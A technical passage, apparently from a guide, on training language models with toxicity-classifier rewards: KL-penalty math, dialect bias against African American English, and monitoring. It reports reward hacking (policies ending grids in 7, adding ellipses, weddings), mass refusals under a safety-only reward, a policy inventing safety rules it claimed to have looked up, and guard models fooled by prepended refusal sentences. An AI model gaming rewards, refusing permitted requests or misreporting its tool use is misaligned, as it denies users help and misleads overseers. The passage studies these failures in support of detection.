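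*Beyond Sparse Rewards* added a second judge, a general language model (GPT-3.5 in the main experiment) that marked the toxic words in each output. The tokens in those words received their own reward. Each model was tested on 10,000 harmless prompts, with 25 continuations per prompt. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation was 52.0% for GPT-2, 4.4% after PPO with Perspective's score alone, and 0.7% after PPO with both judges. The second judge can add its own blind spots. Its instructions list "aggressive swearing" as toxic, and one example in them marks the word "yelling" as toxic in a sentence that reports a cab driver's threat.

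Hugging Face's *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, a guide to the company's TRL training library, takes its reward from a published classifier with two labels, "neutral" and "toxic". The classifier computes an unbounded number for each label, called a logit, and then converts the two logits into probabilities. The guide uses the raw logit for "neutral" as the reward. Training ran more smoothly with it than with the probability of "neutral" or the logarithm of the toxicity score. Training with the raw logit lowered the mean toxicity score of a 2.7-billion-parameter model from 0.188 to 0.092, but that of a 6-billion-parameter model only from 0.170 to 0.151.

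### Quark

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used only the ranking of the scores. Their method was an early alternative to PPO, and later work on detoxification often used it for comparison. They started with GPT-2 Large and 85,000 prompts, and repeated these steps:

1. The model writes an output for each prompt, and Perspective scores it.
2. The program sorts all the outputs collected so far by reward and divides them into five equal groups, or quantiles.
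3. It puts a reward token, a new symbol that stands for the quantile, in front of each prompt.
4. The model trains to reproduce each output when it sees the prompt with that token. A KL term with β at 0.05 keeps it close to the original GPT-2.
5. The model writes new outputs with the token for the best quantile in front of the prompt, and these join the collection.

The model thus learns from both good and bad outputs but associates them with different tokens. After training, users always supply the token for the best quantile.

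Lu and colleagues tested the result on 10,000 harmless prompts and scored the continuations with Perspective. They also showed people pairs of continuations for 100 prompts, with three raters per pair, and asked which was less rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. DAPT, one of the methods they compared, trains GPT-2 further on harmless text.

| Model | Prompts with a toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity | Raters found Quark less toxic | Raters found this model less toxic |
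|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 11.3 | 21% | 7% |
| DAPT | 36.0% | 31.2 | 12% | 12% |
| PPO | 4.4% | 14.3 | 12% | 12% |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 | – | – |

Perspective's figures show a fifteenfold improvement over GPT-2, but the raters saw no difference in 72% of the pairs. They also rated Quark equal to PPO and DAPT, although the paper's summary says Quark beat every other method. On a separate set of story prompts, Quark beat PPO by 15% to 8%.

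The two measures conflict less than they seem to, because a prompt counts as toxic in Perspective's figure if any of its 25 continuations is toxic, whereas the raters compared single continuations. If toxic continuations were spread evenly across the prompts, 52.0% would correspond to about 3% of single continuations. Most pairs would then contain nothing toxic, even if the classifier made no errors. The human ratings support the claim that Quark reduced toxicity, but they can't confirm the size of the reduction.

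Lu and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method removed. Without the KL term, the toxic share on their validation prompts fell from 3.5% to 3.1% and perplexity rose from 12.7 to 13.3, so the term had little effect at that weight. Training only on the best quantile lowered the toxic share to 1.4%, but raised perplexity to 21.9 and made the text much more repetitive.

Because Quark uses only ranks, a bias matters if it moves a text into a different quantile. When most outputs are harmless, the boundaries between quantiles may lie close together at the low end of the scale. Adding a few hundredths to the score of a sentence in African American English (AAE) could then move it out of the best quantile. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their models inherit Perspective's biases but did not measure how much.

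### The best policy under a KL penalty

For rewards that use the score itself, the effect of a bias can be calculated. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives output y in response to a certain prompt, π₀(y) for the reference model's probability, and r(y) for the reward. With Σ for a sum over all possible outputs, the average reward minus the KL penalty is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

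Since r(y) equals β times the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the second sum:

−β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

The quantities π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) are not yet probabilities, because they don't add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π\*, the quantity to maximise is

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

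The first part doesn't depend on the policy. The second part is zero when the policy equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the best possible policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof line by line. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists and control theorists knew this result long before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

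*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the starting belief about what to write and the reward as evidence. On this reading, a classifier that overrates the toxicity of AAE provides false evidence against writing in AAE, and a smaller β gives that evidence more weight.

For two outputs a and b, Z cancels:

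π\*(a) / π\*(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

If the classifier gives one of two equivalent texts Δ more reward than the other, training multiplies the odds of the policy writing that text rather than the other by exp(Δ/β). This factor does not depend on what else the policy could write.

### How far a score gap changes the policy

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write a sentence in AAE and in mainstream English, and that Perspective gives the AAE version a toxicity score of 0.30 and the mainstream version 0.10 (both scores are invented). If the reward is one minus the score, the rewards are 0.70 and 0.90, and the difference Δ is 0.20. At a β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds in favour of the mainstream version by exp(2), or about 7.4. The AAE share falls from 50% to 1 / (1 + 7.4), or about 12%. At a β of 0.05, the factor is exp(4), or about 55, and the share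 falls to about 2%.

The table gives the AAE share of such a pair for other values, always starting from 50%.

| β | Score gap of 0.05 | Score gap of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 46% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 12% |
| 0.05 | 27% | 2% |
| 0.02 | 8% | under 0.01% |

These values of β are realistic. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback* used the largest with whole-text rewards. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* lists 0.02 for its detoxification experiment, but this may be a copying error, because it lists identical settings for its summarisation experiment.

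Without a KL penalty, even the smallest reward gap removes the AAE version from the best policy. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward always pushes towards such a collapse and that a KL penalty only opposes that push. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that each outcome's probability becomes proportional to its reward. For the example pair, with rewards of 0.70 and 0.90, the AAE share would then be 44%.

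A team should apply the formula to each pair, not to the average gap. In the invented paired test of six sentences, the gap was 0.06 for "They be late" and 0.75 for "His ass was tired." At a β of 0.1, the AAE share would be 35% for the first and about 0.06% for the second. A policy trained this way could keep much of the grammar of AAE but lose one of its common expressions almost completely. For the real pair that Sap and colleagues reported, with scores of 0.06 and 0.95, the odds would shift by a factor of about 7,300 at the same β.

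The KL penalty offers little protection because dropping a dialect increases the KL divergence only slightly. If half the outputs are in AAE, never writing it again adds log 2, or 0.69 nats. At a β of 0.1, that lowers the objective by 0.07, while the average reward in the example rises by 0.10. If only a tenth of the outputs are in AAE, the penalty is 0.01 and the reward gain is 0.02. Faal and colleagues let their policy move about 18 nats from the reference model, far more than dropping a dialect requires.

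A larger β would preserve more AAE, but also more abuse. To keep the AAE share in the example at 40%, β would have to be about 0.49. Training would then make an insult that scores 0.90 only five times less likely relative to a harmless sentence that scores 0.10, compared with about 3,000 times at a β of 0.1.

### Probabilities, log-odds and thresholds

The formula depends on differences in reward, which depend on the scale. On the probability scale, the difference between scores of 0.01 and 0.05 is a tenth of the difference between 0.5 and 0.9. Log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), stretch both ends of the scale, so the first difference (1.65) is three quarters of the second (2.20).

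In a classifier with two labels, the difference between the two logits equals the log-odds. Hugging Face used only one of the raw logits, which usually behaves similarly. Either reward makes small differences among harmless texts matter much more than a probability would, and most of a policy's outputs are harmless.

The next table shows the AAE share for two invented pairs, again starting from 50%. A given β means something different on each scale, so the rows are best compared by how the share differs between the two pairs.

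| Reward | β | AAE 0.30, mainstream 0.10 | AAE 0.05, mainstream 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus the score | 0.1 | 12% | 40% |
| Log-odds of being harmless | 1 | 21% | 16% |
| Logarithm of one minus the score | 1 | 44% | 49% |
| 1 below a threshold of 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 50% | 50% |

With log-odds, training reduces AAE more in the pair that scores near zero than in the pair with the larger gap in probability. The threshold reward doesn't penalize AAE in either pair, but in a pair that scored 0.55 and 0.45, the AAE version would lose the whole reward, and the odds against it would rise by a factor of about 22,000.

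Some algorithms, such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several answers to the same prompt, also rescale the rewards during training. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, used GRPO to train models to rewrite toxic sentences. Their reward adds a classifier's weighted probability that the rewrite is non-toxic to a measure of its similarity to the original sentence, so the policy can't score well by writing something harmless but unrelated. They trained the classifier themselves, but the same method would work with a third-party one.

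GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight answers differ only in dialect. The four in mainstream English get a reward of 0.90 and the four in AAE get 0.88. After rescaling, the rewards are +1 and −1, as they would be if the gap were 0.40. If one of the AAE answers were instead an insult with a reward of 0.10, the mainstream answers would get +0.41, the other AAE answers +0.33 and the insult −2.64. As training removes real insults, the rescaling can therefore magnify a small bias whose effect the insults had kept small.

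### Whether Perspective's score is a probability

If the reward is the logarithm of one minus the score, as in one row of the table, and β is 1, the best policy is the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by one minus its score. If the score is the true probability that a reader finds the text toxic, the policy's outputs have the same distribution as the reference model's outputs that a reader doesn't find toxic. This requires calibrated scores, so that, for example, about 70% of texts scored 0.7 are toxic.

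Researchers disagree about whether Perspective's scores are calibrated. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) treats the score as a probability because Jigsaw had adjusted it with isotonic regression, which matches a classifier's raw outputs to the observed share of toxic texts. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* also calls the scores calibrated. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes 0.7 to mean that seven in ten people would find a comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject this reading in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic.

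Both sides may be partly right, because calibration holds only for a particular mix of texts. Suppose a score of 0.8 is correct for a set in which half the texts are toxic. If only one text in ten is toxic, the odds fall by a factor of nine, and a text with the same score has about a 31% chance of being toxic. On the log-odds scale, this correction subtracts the same amount from every score. Subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the best policy, so a log-odds reward avoids this error, but a reward of one minus the score doesn't.

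Tests of Perspective's accuracy also suggest that the right way to interpret its score depends on the texts. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues ran it on 50,000 news-site comments, half of them toxic. It ranked the comments well, with an AUC of 97.2%, about the same as Amazon's service, but its accuracy was 87.8% against Amazon's 92.2%. Its scores were too low for the threshold, so it missed 20.9% of the toxic comments while wrongly flagging only 3.3% of the harmless ones.

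In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, human raters were more likely to find an ordinary language model's outputs toxic when those outputs had higher toxicity scores. After strong detoxification by filtering and steering, most outputs that scored above 0.75 were false alarms. The methods had removed much of the truly toxic text, so mistakes made up a larger share of the remaining high-scoring outputs. Reward training could upset the classifier's calibration in the same way, making a score less trustworthy late in a run than at the start.

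A classifier can be calibrated across all texts and still be biased against some of them. For example, 30% of all texts scored 0.30 might be toxic, but only 10% of the AAE texts with that score. The probability that a text is toxic also depends on who is speaking. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) compared Perspective's identity-attack scores for 300 texts containing reclaimed slurs with the share of annotators who called each text hate speech. The scores were closer to those shares when the annotators treated the author as an outsider (an average distance of 0.22) than when they treated the author as a member of the group the slur targets (0.30). The shares are rough because each text had only six to nine annotations.

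### Choosing the best of several outputs

When a program generates several outputs and keeps the one with the best score, the size of a bias can matter less than its consistency. Suppose half of a model's outputs are in AAE and always score worse than the mainstream ones. The best of four is in AAE only if all four are, which happens with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%. This holds whether the gap is 0.01 or 0.5. Training on a reward of one minus the score, with a gap of 0.20, would produce the same share of AAE outputs at a β of about 0.07.

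With 16 outputs, the AAE share falls to about 0.002%. In practice, scores also vary for other reasons, so an AAE output would sometimes win if the gap were small.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* used a milder version of this selection. The program generated up to four outputs, stopped at the first one that a toxicity classifier scored below 0.01, and returned the lowest-scoring output if none passed. This filter doesn't change the dialects' shares if harmless AAE passes as often as harmless mainstream English, even when the AAE scores are slightly higher. But 0.01 is a strict limit, and if mainstream outputs always passed and AAE outputs never did, the AAE share would again be 6%.

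### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the optimal policy, but a real run usually stops before reaching it and may therefore lose less of a dialect than the tables predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often changes little compared with stopping when the policy has moved a certain distance from the reference model. For a run that relies on early stopping, β alone does not reliably predict the effect of a bias.

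Some training programs, including Faal and colleagues', also change β during the run. The formula uses the final value, which a team may not know in advance.

The calculation also assumes that the language model can represent the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this may be impossible when β is small, whereas the model can easily put nearly all the probability on one well-scored output. Training would then drift towards a few safe phrases, and AAE could disappear along with most other variety, including many mainstream sentences that the classifier scores fairly.

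Other algorithms have different best policies. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the policies GRPO converges to don't follow the exponential formula, so the tables don't apply directly to methods like the one in *Text Detoxification*.

Quark measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the original model to the new one. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the best policy for a reward with this reversed penalty, in which each output's probability is

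β π₀(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the pair with rewards of 0.70 and 0.90, the AAE share would be 19% at a β of 0.1 and 11% at 0.05, compared with 12% and 2% under the usual penalty. The reversed penalty makes it very costly to give up anything the reference model writes often. These figures are only a rough guide to Quark itself, which trains on ranked examples instead of maximising the reward directly.

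Finally, the formula treats each text separately, but all of a model's outputs depend on the same weights. An update that makes "His ass was tired" less likely may also make "They be late" less likely, even if the classifier scores the second sentence fairly. The model could then lose more of the dialect than the paired test and the formula together predict.

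## Noticing when the model exploits the classifier

The exponential formula predicts the effect of a bias that a team has already measured. A policy can also find errors that no test covered. It generates many thousands of outputs during training, and any output that earns more reward than it deserves becomes more likely. The team sees the reward rise and may mistake this for progress.

### Features that go along with the label

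A classifier learns whatever separates its labelled examples, including features unrelated to the label's meaning. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with Sudoku, where a program can check every finished grid. The policy received the first part of a grid and had to complete it. Its reward was a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the completed grid was valid.

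In one experiment, the classifier learned from a million grids, half of them labelled valid. Of the grids labelled valid, 500 were actually invalid, and these were the only grids in the set that ended in a 7. The classifier correctly judged 99.3% of test grids from the same source, but it passed all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that the researchers tried. The policy soon ended about 85% of its grids in 7. Its reward rose above 0.8, while the share of valid grids never reached 15%. By comparison, 74.7% of grids were valid when a generator imitated the grids labelled valid, including the 500 mislabelled ones.

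One wrong label in 2,000 was enough to ruin the policy. A model trained by imitation repeats a mistake about as often as it occurs in the data, whereas reward training makes the mistake more frequent as long as it earns reward.

The table adds two further experiments with different flaws in the classifier's training data.

| Flaw in the training data | Classifier's test accuracy | Average reward in training | Valid grids |
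|---|---|---|---|
| 500 invalid grids ending in 7 labelled valid | 99.3% | above 0.8 | under 15% |
| Nearly all invalid grids repeat a number near the end | 99.9% | about 0.96 | about 7% |
| Every grid ends in 1 | 96.5% | above 0.8 | under 10% |

In the second row, the labels were all correct. Because 99.9% of the invalid grids had a repeated number among the last nine, the classifier could do well by checking only for repeats. The policy learned to avoid repeats and got the rest of the grid wrong. Toxicity classifiers can be exploited in the same way. If abuse usually contains swear words, a policy can express the same contempt without them, and Perspective's high miss rate on ToxiGen suggests that Perspective would often pass the result.

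Pang and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Chinese-to-English translation. Experts had marked the errors in a set of translations, and a classifier trained on their marks scored each word. The experts had found nothing wrong with 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."), so the policy began adding them, until more than three quarters of its translations contained one. BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, never rose above 21.0, compared with 23.1 for a model trained only to imitate. In another run, the policy favoured the word "conduct" and wrote that countries "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus". Training used a KL penalty with β at 0.1 throughout.

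No tester would have put "conduct" on a list of suspicious words. Pang and colleagues suspect that if developers suppressed one such word, the policy would learn to exploit another feature, perhaps one harder to notice. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the use of such features feature-level exploitation and consider it the most common kind of reward hacking. Their chatbot examples include long answers, polite phrases and heavy formatting.

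### Text unlike anything the classifier learned from

In the last Sudoku experiment, every grid in the classifier's training data ended in 1. The classifier passed only 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another digit. Its test accuracy didn't reflect this flaw because the test grids all ended in 1 as well.

Pang and colleagues also trained a summariser, rewarding it with the output of a classifier trained to detect whether a summary was faithful to its source articles. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, but the policy learned to write summaries of two tokens or fewer more than 90% of the time. Summaries that short can hardly contradict an article, so the classifier arguably classified them correctly as faithful, but they were useless.

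They had a subtler failure with BLEURT, a published metric trained on experts' ratings of translations. Reward training raised the policy's BLEURT score from 63.9 to 65.5, but its translations of long passages became steadily more repetitive. Only 0.02% of the translations in BLEURT's training data were highly repetitive, meaning that more than 40% of their three-word sequences were repeats. BLEURT gave the policy's highly repetitive translations an average score of 42.7, slightly higher than the 42.3 it gave those with little repetition. Even a large β did not fix the problem.

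### Errors selected by repeated search

Random errors cancel out over many outputs, but they don't cancel out among the outputs that score highest, because a lucky error is part of what put them there. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. When the score rises, the expected rise in quality is

rise in score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of noise)

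In this model, quality still rises with the score, but more slowly. If the noise has a third of the variance of the quality, quality improves by only three quarters as much as the score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, because human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's comparisons of pairs of answers, then trained policies on the smaller models' scores. The large model's score, which they called the gold score, rose at first and later fell, while the score used as the reward kept climbing. They attribute the fall mainly to the policy producing text unlike what the smaller models were trained on.

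If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, the gold score in reinforcement learning closely followed

gold score = d × (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants for a given reward model and the score starts at zero. The curve's slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak comes where log d equals a/b − 1. The gold score is back to zero when log d equals a/b, at 2.7 times the distance and therefore about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Larger reward models had a smaller b and a later peak. For picking the best of several outputs, a different formula fitted, d × (a − b d), which returns to zero at only four times the KL divergence of its peak. The two methods also use up KL at very different rates, so a safe value for one says little about the other.

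The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy of 6 billion parameters as for one of 1.2 billion. A team could therefore use a pilot run on a small policy to find approximately where a larger policy's gold score will peak, though two sizes are weak evidence. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. The penalty acted much like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

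Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the limit to the amount of data behind the reward model. In their theory, the greatest possible gain in true quality grows roughly as

√(the smaller of K and log M)

where K is the KL divergence in nats and M is the number of comparisons between answers that the reward model learned from. Once K exceeds log M, moving further brings no benefit and risks exploitation. Experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the formula closely. The logarithm of 300,000 is 12.6, and ten times as much data would raise the limit by only 2.3 nats.

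The formula gives a rough check on published settings. Faal and colleagues trained their reward model on 1.8 million comments and let the policy move about 18 nats. The natural logarithm of 1.8 million is 14.4, and by the formula, 18 nats would require about 66 million comparisons. The check is rough partly because a labelled comment isn't a comparison. Many comparisons also have no bearing on a given prompt, which lowers the limit further. A team using someone else's classifier often doesn't know M.

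### Weddings and written numbers

In a well-known case, OpenAI researchers accidentally trained a GPT model too far on a reward for positive sentiment, according to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a blog post from another company, Conjecture. The model ended its stories at a wedding party, whatever the opening. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding. The sentiment classifier probably gave weddings higher scores than other happy events, so ending any story with a wedding earned the most reward.

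The account is second-hand and has no measurements, but it is useful because it describes a failure that shows only when someone reads many stories together. Each story was cheerful and readable, so a person checking them one at a time might have approved them all.

The same post discusses a summariser that OpenAI deliberately over-trained on a reward model built from its own human ratings. The summariser used one template for nearly every text and repeatedly produced misspellings such as "postponees".

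Image generators can exploit a scorer too. Experiments with DDPO, a 2023 method for training them by reinforcement learning, used a vision-language model, which describes pictures in words, to judge whether an image showed the requested number of animals. The generator learned to draw lettering that resembled the number, and the scorer accepted it. A person looking at the pictures would have noticed this immediately.

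### Refusal as a sign of safety

Models currently exploit classifiers mainly by refusing prompts. Training on Qwen3Guard's verdict alone made Qwen3-4B refuse nearly every test prompt, and it still refused 95.2% with its reasoning mode on. This can happen even if the guard model makes no mistakes.

But guard models also misjudge responses that sound like refusals. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets that developers use to train guard models. In WildGuardMix, annotators had labelled all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts as harmless. In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled harmful. Developers often build such datasets by collecting harmless responses from a model that refuses and harmful ones from a model that doesn't. A guard model can then learn that refusal wording means safety, even though a response can apologise and then give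 the dangerous instructions.

To test this, Feng and colleagues took 282 harmful responses and added a sentence such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" to the start of each, changing nothing else. They tried three refusal sentences on each response and, as a control, three other sentences, one about the capital of France. The table shows how often at least one sentence in each set changed the verdict from harmful to harmless.

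| Guard model | Training data | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning | derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard had correctly flagged 67.4% of the unchanged responses, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. The words "fulfill your request" had no effect by themselves, "I cannot" changed 4.6% of verdicts, and more complete refusals changed more. Aegis2's developers had added 5,200 harmless responses that offered alternatives, explained the danger or changed the subject, which may be why refusal sentences hardly change the verdicts of guard models trained on it.

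Qwen3Guard is less vulnerable than WildGuard. A single refusal sentence changed an average of 26.5% of WildGuard's verdicts, compared with 3.1% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard and 7.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter version. Feng and colleagues reduced the average error in seven guard models from 16.4% to 3.4% by suppressing the parts of the network most responsible for it. This requires access to the weights, so it doesn't work with a hosted service.

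They tested guard models, not policies trained on them, so it is unknown whether a policy would learn to apologise first and comply afterwards. An error rate of 3% is not reassuring, because Pang and colleagues' policy exploited a flaw that came from 500 bad labels in a million. The finding also affects measurement. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses WildGuard to check its trained models, and a policy that put an apology before harmful text might have fooled WildGuard. This probably didn't happen in the run that rewarded only safety, since a second judge, the much larger language model Qwen3-235B, rated 99.7% of that run's responses safe.

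### Adding a term against refusal

The Qwen team's remedy, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, was to bring in WorldPM, a reward model that scores helpfulness, and cap the reward for unwanted responses:

- If the reasoning or the answer is unsafe, the reward is the helpfulness score or −10, whichever is lower.
- If the answer is a refusal, the reward is the helpfulness score or −5, whichever is lower.
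- Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

With this reward, an unsafe answer usually scores lower than a refusal, and a refusal scores lower than almost any safe answer. The table shows the results with reasoning mode off.

| Measure | Before training | Guard model alone | With the added terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, according to WildGuard | 64.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
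| Refusals | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Wins on ArenaHard-v2 (open-ended requests) | 9.5% | 8.5% | 10.7% |
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 19.1% | 19.5% | 18.2% |

The added terms ended the mass refusals. They also penalise refusing a harmful request, and all the training prompts came from harmful categories. The policy therefore did best by giving safe, useful answers to dangerous questions, and a guard model can more easily miss a fault in such an answer than in a flat refusal. Qwen3-235B judged 13.5% of the responses unsafe, compared with 1.9% for WildGuard, so the training looks less successful than WildGuard's figure suggests.

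The last two rows show that a model refusing nearly every test prompt lost one percentage point on ArenaHard and nothing on mathematics. A team that watched only its usual benchmarks would have missed the refusals.

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, reward refusals or penalise them depending on the prompt. Their system trains two models against each other. An attacker rewrites prompts to get past a defender, and the defender earns

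reward = safety term + refusal term

Qwen3Guard supplies both the safety term and the refusal term. The safety term is positive for a safe response and negative for an unsafe or controversial one. The refusal term is positive when the defender refuses a harmful prompt or answers a harmless one, and negative when it answers a harmful prompt or refuses a harmless one. The next table sets the size of each term to 1 for illustration.

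| Prompt | Response | Safety term | Refusal term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | refuses | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | gives a safe answer without refusing | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful | gives an unsafe answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmless | refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | gives a safe answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |

Half of the training prompts were harmless. A defender that refuses everything gets an average reward of 1, and one that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts gets 2. With the safety term alone, both would average 1, so nothing would discourage refusing everything.

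Training cut the success rate of disguised attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 36.5% to 2.3% on one test set. The model still answered 96.8% of harmless prompts that were worded like attacks (99.2% before) and 94.5% of ordinary harmless ones (94.0% before). The 14-billion-parameter version's answer rate on ordinary harmless prompts fell from 93.6% to 88.8%. Wen and colleagues' main ablations remove parts of the attacker's training but keep the refusal term, so they don't show how much that term contributed.

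In one of those ablations, a defender trained without an attacker, on plainly worded harmful prompts, answered 99.6% of ordinary harmless prompts but only 49.6% of harmless prompts worded like attacks. It would have scored almost perfectly on a refusal check that used only ordinary prompts.

Qwen3Guard also judged most of the results, so the few figures from another judge are valuable. On plain prompts from the HarmBench test set, Qwen3Guard rated 25.0% of responses harmful before training and 1.9% afterwards. In a separate test with GPT-4o as the judge, the rate fell only from 25.6% to 13.4%. Exploitation would produce this pattern, with the judges agreeing before training and disagreeing after it, but the pattern isn't proof. The two tests may have differed in their settings, and a model from an earlier project, Self-RedTeam, shows a similar gap (4.7% with Qwen3Guard and 19.4% with GPT-4o).

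*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses a third recipe. A safe response to a harmful prompt earns a reward of 1.5. For a sensitive prompt that deserves an answer, safety earns 0.5 and complying earns the other 1.0. The policy could look up safety rules with a tool, but it sometimes invented rules and presented them as if it had looked them up. The researchers had another language model check for this, and they set the whole reward to 0 when it happened.

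All three recipes use Qwen3Guard both to separate safe responses from unsafe ones and to identify refusals. On one test set, the 4-billion-parameter version found 98.4% of refusals, but about one in six of the responses it labeled as refusals were not refusals. A reward term that penalizes refusals also brings in blind spots, and a team should test the classifier behind it like any other.

### Perspective's input quirks

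Perspective has several weaknesses that a policy could in principle exploit. It scores only about the first 500 characters, and it gave a low toxicity score to a common Hindi obscenity written in Latin letters. Formal wording may also help a policy, because it avoids the casual and coarse words that Perspective penalizes, and readers would probably attribute the change to blandness. Disguised spellings can also lower the scores of many toxicity classifiers.

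Classifier errors can also penalize the policy. Programs often cut off an output after a fixed number of tokens, which can leave a fragment such as "ass" from a longer word, and *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* reports that such fragments can trigger toxicity classifiers. The policy then loses reward at random, or learns to avoid some innocent words near the cut-off. Trimming each output back to its last complete sentence solves this. The paper also reports that Perspective tended to agree better with human raters on longer continuations.

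No policy trained on Perspective's score in the runs described so far is known to have used these quirks. This is weak evidence of safety, because work with RealToxicityPrompts commonly samples only 20 tokens, far too few to reach the character limit. A chatbot that writes several paragraphs could reach the limit and exploit it. A team can prevent this by scoring a long answer in overlapping pieces and using the worst score.

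### What to log during training

The reward rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting the classifier, so it can't distinguish the two. The most useful metric to log alongside it is the score from a second classifier that isn't used in the reward. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes this setup with two preference models, one of which trains the policy while both score it. The second classifier must not share the first one's blind spots, which a team can check beforehand with its paired tests.

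The other measurements should use the same fixed prompts at every check:

- **Refusals.** Count them separately for harmful prompts, ordinary harmless prompts and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *Lecture 9* recalls that early chatbots refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, meaning to stop a program.
- **Length.** Both directions matter, since Pang and colleagues' summaries shrank almost to nothing and Eisenstein and colleagues' doubled. Penalising length is not a full solution. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which examined training on preferences without a separate reward model, a length correction did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.
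- **Diversity and repeated openings.** Generate several answers to each prompt and count how many begin with different words. Stock phrases such as "Certainly!" are an early sign.
- **Rising words.** List the words and phrases whose frequency has grown most since the reference model. This list would have exposed "conduct", the ellipses and the weddings without anyone having to guess them in advance.
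- **KL divergence.** Record it at every check, so that a later run with the same method and classifier can stop before the point where this one went wrong.

Low diversity has other causes besides an exploited classifier. *Mysteries of mode collapse* documents narrow, repetitive answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-002. It at first attributed them to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but its author later learned that OpenAI had trained that model another way.

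People also have to read outputs, perhaps fifty at each check. The sample should include random outputs, those that earned the highest reward, and those on which the two classifiers disagree most. Late in a run, it should also include outputs that still score badly. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* found the word "gay" in 30.2% of the outputs that still scored above 0.5 for toxicity after strong filtering with Perspective. Further training to remove such outputs would mostly have taught the model to avoid a topic.

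### When to stop

The following log is invented. The second classifier's score is on the same scale as the reward, and higher is better.

| Step | Reward | Second classifier | Refusals of harmless prompts | Average words | Different openings in 100 answers | KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 3% | 120 | 92 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 4% | 118 | 90 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 5% | 109 | 84 | 7 |
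| 1,500 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 11% | 88 | 61 | 12 |
| 2,000 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 27% | 54 | 23 | 19 |

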